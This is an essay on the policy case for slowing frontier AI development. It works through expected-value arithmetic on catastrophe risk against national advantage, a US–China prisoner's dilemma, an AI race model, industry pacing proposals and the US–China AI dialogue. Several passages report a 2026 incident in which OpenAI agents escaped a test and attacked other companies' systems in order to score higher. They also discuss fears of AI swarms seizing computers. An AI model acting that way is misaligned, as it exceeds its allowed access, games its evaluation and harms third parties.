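In other safety-critical industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and inspectors check that companies comply, according to *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds for AI, because the public bears the risk. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards and argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

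A regulator would find the probability of extinction as hard to measure as OpenAI does. Unlike OpenAI, it wouldn't lose sales by saying no, but a government that wants its country's companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals also has a reason to prefer a loose limit.

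## What slowing down would cost in national advantage

A government can want humanity to survive, believe that slower AI development would be safer, and still refuse to slow down because it fears that a rival would take the lead. Apart from any delay to growth and better health, slowing pays if

(fall in the chance of catastrophe) × L > (rise in the chance that a rival leads) × D

where L is the loss if the catastrophe happens and D is the harm of the rival leading.

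Suppose the United States could lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8% by slowing down, but China's chance of leading would rise from 20% to 50%. If L is the harm from a catastrophe and D is the harm from a Chinese lead, slowing down prevents 0.02 × L of expected harm and adds 0.30 × D. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if D is less than about 6.7% of L. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a Chinese lead would have to be less bad than about 530 million deaths to justify slowing down.

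Two people who both put p(doom) at 10% can disagree about whether to slow down. One thinks a Chinese lead would lose the United States some markets and influence, and sets D at 1% of L. With L at 100, this person expects slowing down to gain 2 and lose 0.3, and so favors it. The other expects that China would use its lead to dominate the democracies by force, and sets D at 30% of L. This person expects the same gain of 2 but a loss of 9, and so opposes slowing down.

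D can be larger still. In June 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, that statement makes D at least as large as L. No slowdown could then pass the test in the example, because it would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points when there are only 10 to remove.

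Whether counting future generations favours slowing down depends on how long the harm from a Chinese lead would last. If the lead meant one bad century, D would be tiny compared with an astronomically large L. But if it led to a permanent worldwide dictatorship, it would harm those generations too, and D could also be astronomically large.

The rise in the rival's chance matters as much as D. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, assumed a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimated that concrete safety demands would affect the race by "maybe 1-2%". If that meant China's chance rose by two percentage points, and the measures still cut the risk by two points, slowing down would be worthwhile for any D smaller than L. But measures with so little effect on the race may well remove less risk.

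### If the rival's AI is dangerous too

The chance of catastrophe probably depends on who leads as well as on what the United States does, which the calculation so far has left out. Suppose Chinese AI would carry the same 10% risk as American AI built at full speed. Without a slowdown, the risk is 10% whoever leads. With one, American AI carries an 8% risk but has only a 50% chance of leading, so the overall risk is 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 10% = 9%. The slowdown now removes one percentage point of risk instead of two, and it is worthwhile only if D is below 3.3% of L.

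Chinese developers might also be less careful. If their AI carried a 20% risk, the overall risk would be 12% without an American slowdown and 14% with one. Even someone who didn't mind which country led should then oppose a unilateral American slowdown. In this example, such a slowdown raises the overall risk whenever the risk from Chinese AI is above about 13%.

| Who slows, and the risk from Chinese AI | Catastrophe without slowing | Catastrophe with slowing | Chance that China leads, with slowing | Slowing pays if |
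| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States alone, ignoring who leads | 10% | 8% | 50% | D is below 6.7% of L |
| United States alone, Chinese AI at 10% | 10% | 9% | 50% | D is below 3.3% of L |
| United States alone, Chinese AI at 20% | 12% | 14% | 50% | Never |
| Both, each cutting its risk from 10% to 8% | 10% | 8% | 20% | Always |

Amodei's view is close to the one in the third row, since he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. There is little public evidence of a large difference between the two. Several American companies' models broke into outside systems in 2026, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

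### Slowing together

In the last row, China's chance of leading doesn't change, so D doesn't affect the comparison. People can support a joint slowdown however much or little they mind a Chinese lead. But each country may do better by breaking the agreement.

Suppose two equal rivals each have a 50% chance of leading if they do the same thing, and a country that slows alone has only a 20% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both race, 9% if one slows and 8% if both do. With L at 100 and D at 20, each country's expected loss is:

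| | The other races | The other slows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It races | 20 | 13 |
| It slows | 25 | 18 |

Each country loses less by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and lose 20 each, although both would be better off if both slowed and lost 18 each. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But the dilemma exists only if D is large enough. Slowing alone removes one point of risk and raises the rival's chance of leading by 30 points, so if D is below 3.3, as it would be for people who care little about who leads, each country should slow even if the other doesn't.

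Verification can change the incentives. If the other country would notice cheating and go back to racing at once, a cheater would lose 20 instead of 13, which is worse than the loss of 18 from keeping the agreement. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, call verification tools essential but say the science behind them is still new and it isn't clear what is technically possible.

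### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to explore what happens without such an agreement. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

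A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity plays the same role as D / L. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capabilities, even its own. Suppose n teams have the same safety level, s, and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, ε.

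- Its chance of winning rises by ε / μ, and winning instead of letting another team win is worth s × e.
- It would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster.

Teams go on cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A high μ raises it, because dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, and one point matters less when skill varies widely.

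The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when everyone can see everyone else's capability. The leader then has to be just reckless enough to stop the runner-up from overtaking. Say the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e is 0.5. If the leader sets its safety at 0.6, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own to 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so the runner-up has no reason to try. If the leader chose any higher level of safety, it would lose the race. It therefore sets its safety at its lead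 divided by e, which can be almost zero when the race is close.

Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding competitors can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With an e of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. When both e and μ are low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

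Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out several features of real teams, which have uncertain information about each other, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their precautions over time. The model also excludes teams that hate a rival so much that they would prefer disaster to its victory (D above L).

A bigger limit for policy is that the teams in the model know about each other's capabilities but can't use that knowledge to enforce a deal. According to a Lawfare podcast, *AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and his co-authors for delaying superintelligence, proposes that the United States and China be extremely open with each other about AI research to prevent racing. Such openness can show whether a rival is keeping its promises, even though it looks like the worst column of the table. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of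 building trust. While their model is a good warning against sharing news of who is ahead when there is no agreement, it is a poor argument against inspections that are part of one.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

On 4 June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, published a post saying the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. They feared that AI systems would soon be able to design their own successors. But they didn't propose that Anthropic stop. According to Quartz, they argued that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation needed. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026) reports that they also warned, as Anthropic had in February, that pausing alone could reduce overall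 safety.

They said a credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. That is hard because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and whoever cheats could take the lead.

There is a strong argument against a long pause by one company. If Anthropic stopped for two years, OpenAI and Google would keep going, so the pause would hardly reduce the chance of catastrophe or increase China's chance of leading. It would mainly change which American company was ahead, which matters much more to Anthropic's investors than to the United States.

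The national-advantage argument against slowing down is weaker when applied to short pauses and minor precautions. Altman told reporters that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents escaped a test and hacked other companies in July. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and it remained in the race after both decisions. A leader can also use some of its lead to work on safety, as Bostrom suggested, and still stay ahead.

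Critics mostly attacked the timing. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted the company's stock market filing a few days earlier. OpenAI objected on different grounds, saying in a report that week that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

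### The September call and its rejection

By September, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. And in the July incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, trying to score higher on a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, though far short of extinction, and he expected the possible damage to grow.

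He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Now he believed that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the p × r × L test, he had raised his estimate of r.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
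2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, on the July letter, quotes an AI safety researcher who wasn't asking anyone to stop training models. He compared AI development to a car, where pausing means stepping on the brakes and pacing means not attaching a giant rocket engine.

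Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed the call.

Donald Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said guardrails were possible but gave no details. On the flight home he denied playing down the risks and said AI would do more good than bad, "by a lot".

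David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied to the companies on the same day. He said he would support slowing down if their unreleased models were so frightening, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Sacks also accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning seeking rules that protect established companies from newer rivals.

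On Monday Trump called the warnings "a hoax" during a phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as "fearmongering". Congressional leaders of both parties said they wanted some safeguards, but neither Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, nor Hakeem Jeffries, the top House Democrat, offered concrete steps.

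### What they disagreed about

The exchange about whether to slow down contained at least four separate disagreements. Trump and Amodei disagreed most plainly about probability. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," Trump told Huang's audience. If that is certain, slowing down cannot reduce the risk of a takeover, so preventing one does not justify any loss of national advantage. Huang also thinks people exaggerate the risks.

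They disagreed much less about D. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", partly because China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. He asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. So Trump didn't answer Amodei by repeating that China must not win.

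On China, they disagree mainly over how much a slowdown would help it. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down by as much as their lead, but no more. If American companies were nine months ahead and slowed by six months, China's chance of leading might hardly change. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. *America First*, an online essay, suggests that slower American progress would also slow the companies elsewhere that release open models, so the lead might survive, but calls this speculation. Amodei's rule is sensible if the lead is large and measurable, but it permits very little slowing if the lead is only a few months and could disappear with the next model release.

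Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, challenges the large D that Amodei and the administration share. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers, which a model's higher test score doesn't provide. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which ability would let China do what to whom, and for how long. He also points out that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes that in Chinese hands it would obediently serve the state. Either fear could come true, but the same AI can't escape control and obey the state at the same time. The more likely someone thinks loss of control is, the less they should expect a Chinese victory to last.

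The dispute over the companies' motives is harder to settle. Sacks said they also wanted protection from lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but observes that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept the companies in the same order would benefit the leader. But companies that were behind also supported the call for a slowdown, and it would be odd for a company that was only pretending to worry to want outside evaluators with inside access.

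People on the other side have interests too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies use the race with China to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. Huang sells the chips that an AI race requires. A person's motives are a reason to check their evidence carefully, but don't change p or D.

Finally, they disagreed about who should act. Sacks is right that a company doesn't need permission to slow down alone, and Anthropic didn't wait for any before inviting evaluators in. But companies that agree to slow down together may well need permission, because their agreement may break competition law. That is why Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver. Leicht adds that the administration could use antitrust law to make such an agreement harder, and that if one major developer defected, almost as much risk would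 remain.

Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. A binding government rule would deal with that objection and with defectors at home, but it wouldn't apply in China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for such a law in November.

China can make the same calculation, with D as the harm of an American lead. Suppose a joint slowdown lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but came with chip restrictions that cut China's chance of leading from 20% to 5%. China should accept only if D is less than 2/15, or about 13%, of the harm of the catastrophe. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to advanced computing. Leicht and Singer think China's position may change if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

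Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't sign an agreement that keeps it in second place permanently, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual agreement. In the example, the restrictions would then be a penalty for refusing the deal, not one of its terms. If China expects a 5% chance of leading without an agreement and a 20% chance with one, it should sign whatever its D is. But China might act before it is throttled. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they could move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

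## What the shared goal has changed in policy

People who disagree about probabilities, limits and foreign rivals can still support the same law. Sunstein's 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* explains how, using the example of endangered species. Some people want to protect rare animals because they think humans have duties to nature. Others worry about the stability of ecosystems, or hope that an obscure species will yield a useful medicine. They can all vote for the same protection, but might never pass it if they had to agree on their reasons first.

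In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied this idea to AI policy. Some researchers studied present harms, others worried about far more powerful future systems, and the two camps seemed divided. Stix and Maas proposed that they work together on policies both wanted, each for its own reasons.

The opposite view is that the goal binds nobody because it sets no numerical limit on risk. A government that has promised to avoid extinction can approve or forbid an AI system and claim either way to have kept its promise.

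Both views can be right, because people can agree on different things. Supporters of a species law agree on a policy measure without settling the reasons for it, whereas the signers of the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* agreed on an aim but not on how to achieve it. Sunstein also discussed agreements on an aim. For example, people can write freedom of speech into a constitution while disagreeing about what it protects, and courts then decide the cases. No court can decide whether a new AI model is compatible with human survival, so agreeing on the aim does little until somebody turns it into a policy measure.

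### What people with different estimates could all accept

The p × r × L test gives a rough idea of which measures those might be. If people's estimates of p run from 0.1% to 20%, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth 0.01% of L to the least worried person and 2% of L to the most worried. Everyone should support it if it costs less than the lower figure, and nobody should if it costs more than the higher one. If the cost falls between the two, people will still disagree, because the answer depends on their estimate of p.

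Suppose L counts only the 330 million Americans alive now, at $10 million a life. L is then $3.3 quadrillion, and the disputed range runs from $330 billion to $66 trillion. Even someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should want the United States to give up $330 billion, about 1% of a year's GDP, for a measure that removed a tenth of that risk.

Few measures can be expected to achieve that much. The next table uses a different share for each of four measures. The shares are guesses, chosen only to show how the calculation works.

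| Measure | Share of the risk removed | Worth if p is 0.1% | Worth if p is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline for AI incidents | 1 in 1,000 | $3.3 billion | $660 billion |
| Testing before release | 1 in 100 | $33 billion | $6.6 trillion |
| Tools for a later slowdown | 1 in 50 | $66 billion | $13 trillion |
| Immediate halt | 1 in 2 | $1.65 trillion | $330 trillion |

A hotline needs a secure line and officials who understand AI, which should cost far less than $3.3 billion. But a government that reports an incident reveals something about its models to a rival. A security official who values that information at tens of billions of dollars could reasonably oppose the hotline at p = 0.1%.

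Testing costs a company little if it pays only for computing time and salaries, but much more if it also has to hold back a finished model for months while competitors sell theirs.

The tools for a later slowdown might include ways to verify what a data centre is doing. They help only if somebody uses them, so the table assumes a one-in-five chance of a slowdown that removes a tenth of the risk. The research costs little, but opponents will also count the cost of the slowdown, since the tools make it more likely. If a slowdown would cost $1 trillion, the expected cost is $200 billion, three times what the tools are worth to someone who puts the risk at 0.1%. The break-even risk is about 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' median.

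The sceptic's answer changes if governments would slow down only after seeing signs of danger. Suppose the sceptic expects such signs in 2% of possible futures, and puts the risk at 5% in those futures and zero in the rest. The overall risk is still 0.1%. Slowing down only when the signs appear has an expected cost of 2% of $1 trillion, or $20 billion, and still removes a tenth of the overall risk, a reduction worth $330 billion. So even a firm sceptic could want the tools, as long as warning signs appear before the danger does and people agree beforehand on what counts as one.

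On most estimates of its cost, an immediate halt would divide people who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% from those who put it at 20%. In Jones's example, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. Losing one year of that extra growth would cost the United States about $2.5 trillion in the first year alone, which the first group would find too much and the second well worth paying. Someone who doubts that AI will do much for growth would estimate a lower cost, while someone who fears a Chinese lead as much as extinction would see far more to lose and could reject a halt at any probability in that range.

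Measures have other benefits as well, such as preventing ordinary cyberattacks. If those benefits, B, are included, the test becomes

p × r × L + B > C

When B is larger than C, the measure passes even without the survival goal. At Thorstad's 0.00002%, the hotline is worth only $660,000 as protection against extinction, which may not pay its staff for long, but it could easily be worth having if it stopped one serious cyberattack. A government that adopted a safety measure between 2023 and 2026 may therefore have been acting mostly on B.

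### What the polls measured

In June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, the research group Rethink Priorities showed it to about 2,400 American adults. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023) reports that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The researchers warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support particular policies, and that others might support a policy without agreeing with the statement.

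The group's survey from that April suggests the warning was sensible. About 70% of respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, somewhat as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, but only 51% supported a pause in some kinds of AI research. The regulator was more popular than the statement, presumably because people also wanted it for reasons other than preventing extinction.

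The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll came closer to a measure by asking about a condition on development. It found that 64% wanted no superintelligence until it was safe, or none at all, and that 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI. But people who say that companies should wait haven't necessarily accepted that wait's consequences, such as getting new medicines later or having a smaller lead over China. Their answers are good evidence that they think p × r × L is above zero, but much weaker evidence that they think it is above C.

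Majorities like these haven't forced the federal government to act on extinction risk. Trump still rejected a slowdown in September 2026, and politicians can fairly easily discount public support when nobody has tested what people would give up for it.

### A letter asking for brakes

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, a request that belongs in the third row of the table, but it didn't ask any company to slow down.

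The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement, so this agreement was wider in one respect. It also named a purpose for government money. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but did want the option of one, with a third party to support it when the time came.

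The letter didn't specify when that time would come, what warning sign should lead to a slowdown, how much slower companies should go, or who would decide. With those details, a sceptic could support the tools without fearing that someone would use them at once. Leaving them out probably made the letter easier to sign, and Hendrycks had kept measures out of the statement three years earlier for the same reason.

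Fear of losing control of AI was a large part of the motive. Many signers worried that AI systems would start to design their successors faster than people could understand them. The July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test determined the timing. That incident could alarm people with no view on extinction, and someone who cares only about computer security could have signed because of it alone.

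The strictest American measures that summer had already come from a different concern. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that on 12 June the government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public for several weeks. According to Nolan, officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar abilities.

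These orders cost the companies sales, which no statement about extinction had done. But they came with few published rules, and they controlled who could use a model after its developer had built it. One of the two OpenAI models in the July incident was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so a restriction on releases wouldn't have covered it. Government measures against cyberattacks may reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but they can leave large parts of that risk unaddressed.

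### The US–China dialogue

The governments of the United States and China have also said that they want AI to stay under human control. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons, perhaps similar to the other's, for thinking the policy was wise, and they negotiated only the announcement. This is close to the kind of agreement Sunstein described.

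Earlier that year, officials from the two countries had met in Geneva to discuss AI but achieved much less. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade and politics.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. The AI model Claude Mythos was the turning point. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminal or terrorist groups. Both governments have reason to fear a hacker with a very capable model, whatever they think about the risk of human extinction.

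Experts disagreed about how much to ask of the American and Chinese governments. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo suggested that the governments define red lines for cyberattacks, biological weapons and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas asked too much of two governments that barely trusted each other. They recommended that specialists exchange testing methods and safeguards. Nearly anyone could accept this because neither side would give anything up, but it can't solve the prisoner's dilemma that keeps both countries racing.

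#### The September agreement

On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that it left out controls on chip exports, the subject on which the two countries have the most at stake. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

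The agreement followed at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in or by November, and open a channel for AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI rather than referring to AI far beyond human ability. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text says "AI".

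The agreement didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side had to disclose. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although some analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

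Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by China's state broadcaster, set out what the November talks should settle in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"):

- what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of behaviour by a model count as a serious loss of control;
- which incidents each country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't;
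- how to bring more countries into the discussion.

Yuyuan Tantian argues that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a collection of cases, which requires reports. This is a strong reason to want even a modest reporting channel, since the lack of past cases is one of the main obstacles to estimating p. The definition of an incident is also very important, because if a country reports only attacks on the other's networks, the collection will omit models that deceived their developers or escaped from a test but did no damage abroad.

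#### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Bessent was still optimistic on 10 November. In a speech reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks so that AI "always remains under human control". The account mentions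 no mechanism for this. On the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Bessent described a more specific result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. If the agreement holds, it goes well beyond the 2024 declaration on nuclear weapons. But Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the same sentence, which are very different commitments. The Chinese account doesn't mention a military agreement.

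These conversations between leaders may have helped, but they weren't the promised exchange between officials. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still gave November as the date of the next session. Neither government appears to have announced a session by the end of the month. The session may have taken place quietly, or the governments may have counted the summit as the session.

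Other business probably mattered more to both sides. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought farm trade was much easier to advance than AI and could help Trump in agricultural states after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent told his interviewer that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead.

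After six months of talks, the two governments had a shared wish for human control and a channel with no public rules for its use. The channel is still worth having, because if an AI system attacked a Chinese power station from an American server, a quick explanation could stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. Most of that benefit is B in the test above, and a government that put the chance of extinction at zero would have nearly as much reason to want the channel.

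### Amodei's proposal and Congress

Amodei's September essay had called for a slower pace. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned that idea into a proposal for American law. Developers of frontier models would have to assess the risks of their systems, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block training runs that were too risky. A company with a model much stronger than the previous one would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next model. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

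The burdens the proposal would impose vary widely. Risk assessments and tests might be light enough for a person at 0.1% to accept. The burden of the waiting period is harder to estimate because it depends on how often much stronger models arrive. A company that built two a year would spend 120 to 180 days waiting, or between a third and a half of the year. A company that built one every two years would wait an average of 30 to 45 days a year. The company could presumably keep selling the model while it waited, so patients and businesses needn't lose as much as they would in a halt.

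A power to block risky AI training could have almost no effect or stop the whole industry, depending on what counts as "risky". A regulator that blocked training runs with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe might never use the power, while one that set the limit at 1 in 100,000 might never allow a very powerful model. People who agree that the government should have this power can therefore still disagree about which training runs it should block.

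Of the measures considered here, this proposal is most closely tied to the survival goal. A rule about models that build other models does little to prevent today's cyberattacks, and makes sense mainly to someone who fears losing control of the models that result. That may be why it met more resistance. Sacks dismissed it as "regulatory capture", the charge he had made in September, and Axios reported in December that AI leaders were still pleading with the government to act. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call, but supporting a slower pace in general doesn't commit them to this law.

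Congress already had a bill with some of the same provisions. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The programme would cover loss of control as well as weapons. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. The Democrats won control of that Congress in November, which may improve the chances of a new version, although Trump could veto it.

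The annual defence bill had better prospects that December. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026) describes efforts to use it to restrict China's access to chips. People who worry about extinction might support such controls to give American companies time to slow down, while those who want to win the race might support them to keep the lead. The two groups agree on the measure for now, but they will disagree as soon as anyone proposes giving up some of that lead for safety.

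An earlier vote shows how much a coalition with mixed motives can achieve. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort, wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians. State officials defended their own powers, and AI safety groups feared that the ban would leave the most dangerous systems unregulated. Less than three months later, California passed its law on catastrophic AI risk, which the ban would have put in doubt. Very few of the 99 senators can have been voting about human extinction, but their vote helped keep it possible for states to regulate that risk.

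### The climate convention

Governments have agreed before to avoid a disaster without defining it. In 1992, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change committed its members to preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". It didn't specify what temperature or greenhouse gas concentration would be dangerous.

The text committed rich countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the United States had refused to accept a binding target. By 2000, American emissions were roughly 15% higher than in 1990.

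But the agreement also required countries to report their emissions, which gave them common figures to argue about. Its members have met almost every year since 1995 and negotiated the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 under it. Countries that would never have signed a strict treaty in 1992 joined a process that could later produce one.

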